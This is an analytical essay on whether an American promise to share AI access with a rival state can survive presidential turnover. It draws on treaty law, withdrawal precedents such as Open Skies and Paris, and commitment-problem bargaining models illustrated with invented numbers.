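# Can an American Promise to Share AI Outlast the President Who Makes It?

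## What an American president can promise

In AI policy, a sharing offer is a promise by the leading state to give others some of what it gains from AI: use of its systems, technology, computing power, income or a say in decisions. The leading state usually wants restraint or cooperation in return. Suppose Washington offers a rival government's ministries, hospitals and firms use of the best American AI models for twelve years, over a connection that American staff monitor, if the rival halts its own most advanced training runs (the long computations that produce new models). The rival gives up something valuable at the start and receives the benefits year by year.

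The rival's negotiators will therefore ask who will be president in year five. American presidents serve four-year terms, so there will have been at least one inauguration by then, and the winner may have campaigned against the deal. The Constitution in effect limits any one person to ten years in office, so no president who signs a twelve-year promise can see it through. Meanwhile, the rival's best researchers will have moved to other work and its own models will have fallen behind. If a new president closes the connection, the rival cannot simply return to where it stood when it signed. It wants a credible commitment, a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because keeping it will suit him or breaking it will be hard.

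### What there is to share

How hard the promise is to break depends partly on what Washington shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three groups of options. A state can share the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. It can widen access to finished systems through applications, openly released models or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model the developer keeps). Or it can pass on money from company profits or tax revenue. A government bargaining with a rival might also offer a say in decisions, such as the right to propose tests that a new American model must pass, or a vote on its release.

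These things differ in how easily the giver can take them back. Model access is the easiest to adjust, since the provider can offer last year's model, slow it down, filter its answers, log every request, or close the account. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, so no later president can recall them. Chips fall somewhere in between. Chips installed in the rival's own data centre keep working until they wear out, but the owner of an American data centre can cut off computing time there. An annual payment can stop at any budget, and a committee seat lasts as long as the committee does.

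A second distinction, between benefit sharing and power sharing, concerns relative strength. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. Power sharing gives the recipient something that shifts the balance between it and the giver, such as the weights of the strongest model, enough chips to train a competitor to that model, or a veto over its use. The two overlap, because a large enough income that nobody can revoke also buys strength. The twelve-year offer is benefit sharing, because monitored use of a model leaves Washington in control. That control makes the offer easy to make and to cancel. The rival would be giving up power, since it would stop building the technology itself, and it may reasonably hold out for power in exchange.

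Washington has reasons to refuse. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could spread dangerous capabilities or sharpen competition in ways that make development less safe. They also note that a powerful state could use the recipient's reliance to press it on other policies, which a state with geopolitical aims may see as an advantage. The ability to cut off access reassures the American side, but it is also the rival's main reason to doubt the promise.

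### Four kinds of promise

A president can put the offer to a foreign government in four legal forms.

| Form | Who must approve | Binding in international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | North Atlantic Treaty (1949) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement |
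| Sole executive agreement | The president, on his own constitutional authority | Yes | Vietnam peace agreement (1973) |
| Political commitment | The president or officials acting for him | No | Iran nuclear deal (2015) |

An Article II treaty, named for the part of the Constitution that provides for it, is the hardest kind of agreement to obtain. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, and the Senate then votes on a "resolution of ratification." As the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains, this vote gives the Senate's consent, which allows the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it. Senators can attach reservations and other conditions, and Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) notes that a president who rejects those conditions cannot ratify. With all hundred senators voting, thirty-four can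 block a treaty. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994 with support from business and military leaders, but in 2012 thirty-four senators committed to voting against it.

A congressional-executive agreement avoids that hurdle by going through both houses as ordinary legislation. Congress can authorise such agreements in advance, as it did in a 2018 statute on sharing data with foreign governments, or approve a finished text, as it did with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA. In 1954 it used this route to approve an agreement on building the St Lawrence Seaway that the Senate had earlier rejected as a treaty. Senate rules still usually require sixty votes to end debate on a bill, so a simple majority is often not enough, though trade law has at times guaranteed a prompt vote.

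It is doubtful that senators would accept approval by simple majorities in both houses for an AI bargain, because a pact that halts a rival's training runs looks much like arms control. Congress did approve the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons that way. But after 1991, when the Senate consented to arms-control treaties, it routinely declared that such agreements should require a two-thirds Senate vote. Mulligan reports that no court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties.

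A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, and presidents have used such agreements for major commitments. The State Department cited only the president's Article II powers for a security agreement with Ukraine, the US–Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund, and the agreement that founded the Board of Peace, a multilateral body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A president might share AI income through an arrangement similar to the investment fund. But courts have upheld sole executive agreements mainly where presidents settled claims with foreign governments, and in the leading case, from 1981, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's long acceptance of the practice. Mulligan finds it unclear whether courts would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposes in a field where the president's own authority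 is in doubt. The president also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

The political commitment, which is non-binding, is the easiest to make. The State Department bases all such commitments on the president's authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service's examples include a June 2026 memorandum of understanding with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. These promises can carry moral and political weight, and governments do keep many of them. According to the Government Accountability Office's *International Commitments* (2026), an American agency must consult the State Department before it signs a binding agreement, but it needs no specific authorisation for a non-binding instrument and reports it afterwards. Congress exempted instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the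 intelligence agencies from that reporting rule. A deal over the most capable AI models could easily rest on those authorities, in which case the legislators whose support would help it last might not receive the text.

Executive orders and agency licences are domestic acts that do not commit the United States to another country. An executive order is the president's written instruction to his own officials. A licence is an agency's permission to a company, for instance to export advanced chips. A successor can revoke an order by signing another, and officials can tighten the licensing rules. These acts matter because the government uses them to carry out a promise to share AI. Mulligan writes that non-binding instruments leave existing legal authorities in control, so a president who has made a political commitment to supply chips still needs an agency to issue the export licence under the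 ordinary statute, in the first year and in the fifth.

### How rare treaties have become

If past practice is a guide, an AI sharing deal would very probably not be a treaty. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States concluded 375 Article II treaties and 2,744 other binding agreements, so treaties made up 12 per cent of the total, according to Hathaway's 2008 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Treaties' End*. Mulligan cites estimates that more than nine in ten American international agreements have been executive agreements. Partway through his first term, Donald Trump had sent the Senate a single treaty, a historic low according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*.

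The raw numbers overstate the decline, because a minor administrative arrangement counts as much as a military alliance. Through 2015 presidents still sent the major agreements on arms control, human rights and taxation to the Senate, with trade as the main exception. The raw numbers also omit political commitments, some of which are included in a newer count by GAO. It found that the State Department reported 311 unclassified agreements and significant non-binding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. Of the 156 that GAO sampled, 101 were binding agreements and 55 were instruments without legal force. GAO gives no separate figure for Senate treaties, so its count cannot update Hathaway's percentage, but it shows that promises with no legal force are an ordinary part of American diplomacy.

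### Binding abroad, revocable at home

International and domestic law both govern the twelve-year offer, but they lead to different conclusions about whether it still holds in year five. Under international law, an agreement binds the state even after a change of government. Domestic labels hardly matter there, because a "treaty" in international law is any agreement between states that they intend to have international legal effect (Kirgis 1997, *International Agreements and U.S. Law*). A sole executive agreement signed in 2027 would bind the United States under the president's successor in 2029 as much as a Senate-approved treaty would, for as long as it stayed in force.

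Domestic law determines who in Washington may act, and it often lets a few people, or one, undo what the country has promised. *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), points out that Congress can pass a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, even though the treaty binds the country internationally. American courts then apply the statute, and the United States breaches the treaty while its officials are following domestic law. Some treaty provisions create no domestic rights, and so never reach the courts, unless Congress passes legislation to carry them out. Many agreements also allow a party to leave after giving notice, so a president can often withdraw without breaking them, as happened with the Paris climate agreement. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so abandoning it is not a breach.

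International law does allow the injured side to take countermeasures. According to ASIL, the United States did so when France broke a 1946 air services agreement, and an arbitral tribunal upheld them. That remedy suits air traffic, where each country can withhold roughly what the other has withheld, but it suits the AI bargain badly. A rival that has lost its model access could resume training as a countermeasure, but it would resume several years behind, and no tribunal could restore the lost time.

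For this reason, whether the deal is binding matters less to the rival than it first appears, and who in the United States can end it matters more. Hathaway argues, counterintuitively, that an agreement both houses approve after negotiation is a firmer commitment than an Article II treaty, because it rarely needs a separate law to take effect, is often easier to enforce, and can carry stricter rules against unilateral withdrawal. She does not give the same standing to agreements that Congress merely authorises in advance. Of her three reasons, only the rules against withdrawal would count in year five, and only if Congress writes them into the approving law.

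### What the president has to give

Private companies own most frontier AI, so whatever legal form a promise takes, a president can offer only what he can permit, buy or order. Permission is the simplest. The government can allow a developer to serve foreign customers or a chip maker to export its chips, but that does not oblige either to sell. Buying is more dependable, because the government can contract for computing time or model access and pass it on to the rival. Congress would have to fund this, and it normally appropriates money a year at a time, so a twelve-year purchase would need repeated renewal.

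A president's orders need authority from a statute or the Constitution. During the Korean War, President Truman took control of the country's steel mills to keep production going. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who tried to compel an AI developer to serve a foreign rival for twelve years would face the same test, and would probably need a new law authorizing the order.

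Companies may cooperate willingly. Dennis and colleagues note that OpenAI's charter lists broadly distributed benefits as its first principle, though they also count the competing interests of companies and governments among the reasons sharing may prove unworkable. A charter states a company's own aims, and a foreign government cannot enforce it. A promise to share the "best American models" also covers models that nobody has built yet. In year five, the best models may belong to a company that had no part in the bargain, and whoever is president then would have to obtain its agreement, pay its price or find a law that compels it.

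## How a rival values a promise that can be cancelled

Both governments could gain from the twelve-year bargain and still fail to reach it. Washington would get a slower and less dangerous contest, and the rival would get good models without paying for training runs that might never catch up. But the rival will refuse if it expects a later president to cut off its access once its own programme has stopped. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides miss a deal they would both prefer, because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it and nobody could prevent that.

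### Why a good deal can fail

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls his central idea, that a bargainer's power over an opponent may depend on his power to bind himself. In a 1956 essay, he imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can now believe the buyer when he refuses to go higher, because going higher would cost the buyer another $5,000.

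A promise can work in the same way if a president would lose something valuable by ending the rival's access, because the rival then need not judge his character. But according to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat burdens him when it fails and he must carry it out. In the sharing offer, the rival gives up its lead time at the start, and Washington must then provide access for twelve years. A president who takes office in year five inherits the obligation to keep sharing in return for something his country already has.

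Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. He imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can make the other believe it. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

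A state that is growing stronger has a similar problem. It would like to promise not to demand more later, so that its neighbour leaves it alone while it is still weak, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to get more. A neighbour that expects its bargaining position to worsen enough does better to fight at once. Fearon stresses that this neighbour need not fear an attack, because the peace it would later have to accept is reason enough to fight. In his example, the United States, which had no fear of an Iraqi invasion, fought for Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining great bargaining power through oil. A government that had halted its AI programme could likewise be safe from attack and still have to accept whatever terms the leader in AI offered.

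Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in strength must be before bargaining fails. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, and either can take a step, such as war, that secures it a share but wastes some of the benefits. In the AI case, that step could be continuing to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole stream is worth 100 and that each side could secure 45 by racing today, which would waste the other 10. Suppose also that Washington expects its lead to grow until it could secure 70. It would then accept no less than 70, so it can credibly promise the rival at most 30. The rival races now because that gets it 45, although an even split that both sides had to honour would have given each of them 50.

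Powell's general condition for bargaining to break down is that the shift in power exceeds the gain from agreeing: δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]. Here t is the present period, B is the value of the whole stream, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining parties can each secure alone, and δ is the weight each party gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 1, the shift in the example is 25 and the gain is 10.

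Powell lists several reasons why parties may be unable to commit to future shares, including that one Congress cannot bind another. In Fearon's model, states know each other's aims perfectly, and those aims never change. A rising state breaks its word because it has become stronger, whoever leads it. An American promise can also fail when the balance of power has not changed, because an election has replaced the president who made it.

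### Putting a number on the doubt

Invented figures can illustrate how much this second danger could reduce the offer's value. Suppose model access is worth 10 a year to the rival, or 120 over twelve years if Washington keeps its word throughout. If the parties sign at the start of a presidential term, the deal spans three terms, with new ones starting after years four and eight. The reversal risk, h, is the rival's estimate of the chance that Washington cancels the promise at each of those two points.

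The first four years are safe and bring 40. The next four bring another 40 only if the promise survives the first change, which has a probability of 1 − h. The last four depend on its surviving both. The expected value is therefore

40 + 40(1 − h) + 40(1 − h)².

At h = 0.5 that comes to 40 + 20 + 10, or 70. At h = 0.2 it is 97.6.

This counts only the access the rival loses if Washington cancels. The rival would also have lost ground while its own programme stood still. If that second loss is L, the rival must subtract L times the chance that Washington cancels at either point, which is 1 − (1 − h)². With L at 60 and h at 0.5, it subtracts 45 from 70 and is left with 25.

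| Reversal risk h | Chance the deal lasts twelve years | Value if cancellation causes no further loss | Value if cancellation costs the rival 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 120 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 97.6 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 70 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 49.6 | −8 |

At h = 0.8 the offer is worse than nothing for the rival, even before it counts what it gives up by halting. If it values that loss at 50, it will accept only if h is below about 0.34.

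Washington could try to make up for the doubt by offering more. It would have to raise the yearly benefit from 10 to about 17 to make a promise with h = 0.5 worth as much to the rival as one with h = 0.2. It could also provide more of the benefit early. Providing 20 a year in the first term and 5 a year afterwards keeps the total at 120, but at h = 0.5 and L = 60 it raises the offer's value from 25 to 50. However, from year five the rival would receive little for its restraint and would have less reason to continue it.

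Using one h for both changes is a simplification, because the same president may be re-elected at the first. If he signs at the start of his first term, the rival might put the first risk at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, which makes the offer worth 88 before any loss L. If he signs at the start of his second term, he must leave at the first change. Reversing the risks to 0.5 and then 0.2 lowers the offer's value to 76, because an early cancellation takes away more years.

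A president can also change his mind between elections. If there is a 5 per cent chance of cancellation at the start of every year in which no new term begins, the value at h = 0.5 falls from 70 to about 60. He could also degrade the service without ending it, but the formula treats the promise as either in force or cancelled.

The formula also leaves out time. Most governments would rather have a benefit now than in ten years. If the rival counts each year's benefit at 90 per cent of the one before, a promise that Washington certainly keeps is worth about 72 instead of 120, and one with h = 0.5 is worth about 49. Doubt about the promise then removes a smaller share of its value, because the years at risk are the later ones, which the rival values least. A government that plans for decades therefore has more to lose from American elections than an impatient one.

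The most serious omission is that the rival could cheat. It could secretly keep a research team together, so that it would lose 30 instead of 60 if Washington cancelled. This is worth 22.5 to the rival at h = 0.5 and 10.8 at h = 0.2, so greater doubt about Washington roughly doubles the gain from cheating. Washington will suspect this and offer less, or demand inspections.

Inspections can deal with that half of the problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would be a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that everyone hold back, and races only because it expects the others to race. They propose verification, so that each side could check that the other has no such project. Inspectors could establish whether the rival's training runs have stopped, but not what a future president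 will want.

### Changed aims and changed strength

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a more serious promise than access to models. They ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. They fear that a rival without this assurance might attack first. The two obstacles they identify, which they call type shift and power shift, also apply to an offer to share AI.

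A type shift is a change in what a state wants. In standard models of signalling, each state has a hidden "type", such as restrained or aggressive, that stays fixed for the whole game. Patell and Guest object that officials come and go, and that those who stay may change their aims, perhaps more so as great power comes within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, c the harm a preventive war would do to the rival, and V the harm American aggression would do to it. The rival holds back only while p is no greater than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, it tolerates a risk of up to 20 per cent, but if V is 1,000, it tolerates only 2 per cent. When a country's survival is at stake, even a small chance of a hostile successor is therefore enough to make the assurance fail.

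This threshold assumes that no penalty restrains the aggressive type. In an earlier version of Patell and Guest's game, the United States faces a penalty if it breaks its word, and a penalty larger than the gains from aggression restrains even the aggressive type. A change of type would then be harmless unless the new president saw a larger gain from aggression than his predecessor did, or did not face the penalty. A promise could therefore survive a change of president if the penalty for breaking it passed from one president to the next.

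A power shift is a change in relative strength that leaves a government with less to lose from breaking a promise than when it made it. Patell and Guest note that if AI brings enormous economic growth, a forfeit that looks huge today could become trivial. Reputation could also matter less. Suppose, with invented figures again, that cancelling in year five would save Washington 40 but lose it 50 in cooperation with other governments. Washington would keep its promise. If its lead had grown so large by then that it needed other governments much less, it might lose only 15, and it would cancel.

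Patell and Guest doubt that voters or foreign governments would severely punish a country with a decisive lead for breaking a promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seems to gain from it. Foreign governments punish through later dealings, which may matter little to a state with such a lead. Fearon's gunslingers face the same limit, since retaliation requires a survivor who can retaliate. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise could still hurt the United States, because ruling as a hated tyrant may be worse for it than simply outgrowing its adversaries, but they think this harm is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself.

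The strength of this objection depends on whether a decisive lead is possible. Patell and Guest call that unclear, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would require both a very rapid leap in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, other states could keep rough parity by running their own programmes. But the sharing offer requires the rival to stop its programme, so the bargain itself would shift power even if progress were only moderately fast. In the numerical example, L would grow with the length of the halt. If the rival lost 60 from cancellation at the first change of term and 120 at the second, the offer at h = 0.5 would be worth 10 instead of 25.

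Fearon and Powell both studied bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession now weakens a state's position in future bargaining. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that such a state may still prefer a long series of small concessions to a war, provided that no single concession changes the balance of power abruptly. Powell showed that when fighting destroys part of what the two sides are dividing, only a fairly large shift in power can bring on a war. For the AI bargain, this suggests a staged halt, in which the rival gives up a little capacity as each block of benefits arrives. A training programme may not divide so evenly, because losing one key team might set it back more than closing several data centres.

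### Paying to be believed

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two costly ways for leaders to make others believe them. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer later, typically through punishment by voters, if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's longer list, which adds costs a government pays later whatever it does and costs it pays now and can partly recover.

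| Signal | When the government pays | What it might look like in a sharing deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Adapting American models to the rival's languages and hospitals |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a support centre that the treasury must fund in any case |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold against it |
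| Reducible cost | At once, with some or all of it returned if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party (escrow) |

A sunk cost can show that a government is serious, because one that did not care would not spend the money. Patell and Guest argue that this signal fails when a decisive lead is at stake. Both a restrained and an aggressive government want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one wants it more, since it expects to dominate afterwards. The aggressive government would therefore pay any sum the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. A conditional cost can work, because the government can avoid it by keeping its word, but it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

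A sharing offer has smaller stakes than a promise not to conquer, so sunk costs may work better as a signal of intent. A president who spends heavily on adapting models for a rival's hospitals is probably not planning to cut them off next spring. But the spending is evidence only of his own intentions, and his successor may have opposed it. A sunk cost therefore makes the promise more credible for the years before the next election but has little effect on h.

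In practice, a measure often both costs money up front and changes what a government will want to do later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government must pay for a mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilising also improves its chances in a war and so changes its incentives. A data centre that Washington built to serve the rival would have a similar double effect. Washington would already have spent the money, and running the centre would cost a successor less than building it had cost his predecessor. Anything that lowers the cost of keeping the promise gives every later president more reason to keep it, whatever he thinks of the deal.

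Some institutions may create commitments and also send costly signals. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats these as two separate ways in which institutions can influence states, and says that earlier writers often confused them. For example, a two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty would show the rival that support for the deal crosses party lines, which is information about how the next president's party sees it. Whether the vote also makes the deal harder to leave is a separate question.

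The succession problem affects public pledges most directly. A president who stakes his reputation on the offer will lose face if he cancels it, but the next president may have won votes by promising to cancel it, and would then lose face by keeping it.

### Whose word is it?

A reputation for keeping promises could belong to a leader or to a country. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that governments can aim their punishments at leaders. If a leader cheats, other states refuse to cooperate with his country until someone else replaces him. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who breaks agreements, because doing so restores the trade or other benefits he lost them. A leader whom voters can easily remove therefore keeps his word. On this view, democratic leaders make good partners because they are replaceable, but the rival in the AI bargain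 counts this against them.

The argument is only partly reassuring about the year-five problem. If a successor cancels the access deal, foreign governments could treat him as a cheat and refuse to cooperate with him until he leaves office. But he will worry about that only if voters mind losing the cooperation, and they have little reason to mind when the benefit goes mainly to a foreign rival. Even if voters do replace him, the next president can restore access but cannot give back the years in which the rival did no training. And if foreign governments judge each leader separately, one president's good record does not help the next.

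Others hold that the reputation belongs to the state. A new president inherits the same agencies, the same withdrawal laws, many of the same officials and, under international law, his predecessor's binding agreements. When a president cancels a deal, foreign governments also learn how easily American presidents can do so, which affects how they judge every later offer.

Suppose the rival thinks the United States is equally likely to be reliable, with h = 0.2, or unreliable, with h = 0.8, so the average risk it expects is 0.5. If the first successor keeps the deal, a rival that believes states have reputations raises the odds of "reliable" from one half to four fifths, and the risk it expects at the next change falls to 0.32. A new offer on the original terms would now be worth 88 to it before any loss L, up from 73.6 at the start. (The starting figure is a little above the earlier 70 because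 a country that keeps its word at the first change is more likely to keep it at the second.) A rival that believes only individual leaders have reputations learns that this successor kept his word, but still puts the risk from the next one at 0.5.

Presidents and countries probably both have reputations, and how much each matters depends on the promise. The more a deal depends on the president's own decision, as an unsigned understanding on model access would, the more reason a rival has to judge the president. The rival has more reason to judge the country when Congress has voted for the arrangement and agencies and companies have built routines around it. Patell and Guest write that an adversary may be more willing to believe a state, or an individual official, with a record of restraint. They also suggest appointing such officials, but warn that someone's conduct under today's constraints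 may be a poor guide to how he would behave with a decisive lead.

### Does a record count at all?

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) went further, arguing that leaders pay little attention to past conduct when they judge whether an opponent will carry out a threat. Press studied what decision-makers said to one another in the crises of the 1930s, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. In his account, they asked whether the opponent had the strength to act and enough at stake to use it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

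A rival weighing the sharing offer should therefore look less at America's record and more at the position of the president in year five. It would ask what he saves by cancelling, which American companies would lose income, and how badly he still needs the rival's restraint. A widening lead would raise h even if earlier presidents had kept their promises faithfully.

Jonathan Mercer raised a psychological objection in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character, and conduct they welcome to the other side's circumstances. Observers welcome an adversary backing down in a crisis, so they attribute it to his situation, and he rarely gets a reputation for weakness. Mercer wrote about resolve, but his reasoning extends naturally to promises. If Washington kept the connection open, the rival would conclude that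 this happened to suit Washington, whereas closing it would convince the rival that Americans cannot be trusted. Twelve years of good conduct would then do little for America's reputation, while one cancellation would do it lasting harm.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo defended the importance of reputation in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that because a state with a strong reputation faces fewer challenges, studies of crises miss the cases where reputation worked. They also argued that leaders judge an opponent's interests partly by its past conduct, so Press's contrast between interests and record is too sharp. Statistical and experimental studies have tested several of these claims.

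Press's cases also involve threats, which limits how far they apply to a promise. In a crisis over Berlin, each side could count the other's missiles and see what it stood to lose that month. The sharing offer depends on the interests of a president who may not yet have entered politics, and the rival cannot observe those. It can observe how earlier presidents treated inherited agreements, and it would be odd to ignore the only evidence it has. That evidence weakens as the lead grows, though, because no president has had to decide whether to honour an inherited promise while holding the kind of advantage that Patell and Guest describe.

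## How presidents leave agreements, and the case of Paris

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Curtis Bradley, an international law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote in an email to Schonhardt for *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (2026) that presidents acting alone had made almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past fifty years. A rival weighing the twelve-year offer would want to know whether any of the four legal forms could slow down a president who wanted to leave in year five.

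### Who decides and how long it takes

Under international law, an agreement's own exit clause governs withdrawal and usually sets a notice period. If there is no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and then on at least twelve months' notice. Domestic law determines who may send the notice, and in practice the president does.

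| Legal form | Who decides in practice | Notice due | Who could object | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president | Whatever the exit clause requires | The Senate, or both houses by statute | Six months for the Open Skies Treaty, a year for the UN climate convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, unless the approving law limits him and he accepts the limit | Whatever the exit clause requires | Both houses, which voted for it | Six months under NAFTA's exit clause |
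| Sole executive agreement | The president | Whatever the exit clause requires | Congress, though it has no vote of its own to defend | A year for the Paris Agreement, after a three-year wait |
| Political commitment | The president | None, unless the text asks for it | The other government, without a legal claim | None, as with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 |

The United States may need the consent of 67 senators to join a treaty, but it can leave by sending one letter to the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records.

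Approval by both houses has not made exit harder so far. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the president could leave NAFTA without new legislation. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the office reasoned that Congress had authorised him to carry out the agreement and had put no limit on his power to leave. The Office of Legal Counsel (2018) also pointed out that a trade agreement could qualify for the fast procedure in Congress only if a party could end it "upon due notice" after a set period. An AI deal that used the same procedure would have to let parties leave too.

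A political commitment offers the least protection, and outsiders may not know it exists. Legislators who have never seen a commitment cannot object when it is cancelled. *Lawfare*, a national security law publication, is suing the State Department for failing to disclose agreements and non-binding instruments as a statute requires. Anderson (2026), in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, reports that a federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2026.

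### Why the courts have stayed out

President Jimmy Carter ended the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan to open formal relations with China. Senator Barry Goldwater and other legislators sued, and a federal appeals court upheld Carter's power to end the treaty according to its terms. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and ordered the suit dismissed, but no majority agreed on a reason. Four justices called the dispute a political question, one left to the elected branches, because the Constitution does not specify the Senate's role in ending treaties. Justice Lewis Powell thought a court could decide such a case, but only after Congress as a body had confronted the president, which it had not done.

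Lawyers often overstate how conclusive the case was. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia University, says the Court ruled that this was a political question, but only four of the nine justices held that view. Lower courts have still followed those four. After George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 limit on missile defences, Representative Dennis Kucinich sued. According to Nevitt and Patel's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026), a district court dismissed his case in 2002 as a political question.

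The nearest thing to an agreed statement of the law is the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts may follow it but do not have to. Sue Biniaz, a former climate envoy who helped design the Paris Agreement, and the law professor Jean Galbraith summarise it in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Under the Restatement, a president may take the country out of a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited it. Congress therefore has some room to bind a president if it acts before he withdraws.

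Anyone who wanted a court to enforce such a limit would first have to show a concrete injury. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, told Schonhardt that this is a particular problem with climate change, because everybody is harmed and no one can easily claim an unusual loss. An AI deal might produce better plaintiffs, such as an American developer that could show how much money it lost when its contract to serve the rival's ministries ended. But a court would probably award that company money without restoring the rival's access.

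### The 120 days that Congress could not enforce

In 2019 Congress tried to limit the president's power to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its 34 members, including Russia, to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. American military officials complained that Russia gained more from the flights and broke the rules. Some politicians worried that leaving would hurt the country's reputation, and Senator Robert Menendez said it would help Russia portray the United States as an unreliable partner in the region. A House bill would have barred the use of defence money for leaving, with exceptions. Congress settled for a milder rule in section 1234 of that year's defence act, which required the secretaries of state and defence to inform four committees 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. They also had to confirm that leaving served national security and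 that they had consulted the other parties.

Donald Trump signed the act but said he would apply the rule only as far as it was consistent with his exclusive powers. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the president had ordered the notice sent immediately. The treaty required six months' notice, so the exit became final on 22 November.

Those 120 days could have left the final decision to Joe Biden. If Trump had waited, the notice would have gone out in mid-September and taken effect in mid-March 2021, two months after Biden's inauguration. Biden could have cancelled the notice before then. His administration later chose not to rejoin the treaty, so the United States might have left anyway.

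The written justification is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The office argued that the president's duty to carry out treaties includes using any right to withdraw that a treaty gives the United States. It added that only the president speaks for the country to foreign governments, and that a notice of withdrawal is such speech. It concluded that Congress cannot make him wait, but advised him to respect the waiting period where he could, as a courtesy. It relied mainly on long practice, and also cited Bradley's observation that the Senate routinely consents to treaties with exit clauses, knowing that presidents claim the right to use them alone.

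Past practice supports the office's position less than the office suggests. Earlier presidents had left treaties while Congress was silent or divided. Arms Control Wonk (2020) pointed out that none of the other recent exits had involved a direct clash between the two branches, whereas here Congress had passed a law restricting withdrawal. The office quoted the Restatement to support the president's power to use an exit clause, but the Restatement makes that power subject to limits Congress or the Senate has already set. ASIL reports that the Democratic chairmen of two House committees called the exit a "direct violation" of section 1234.

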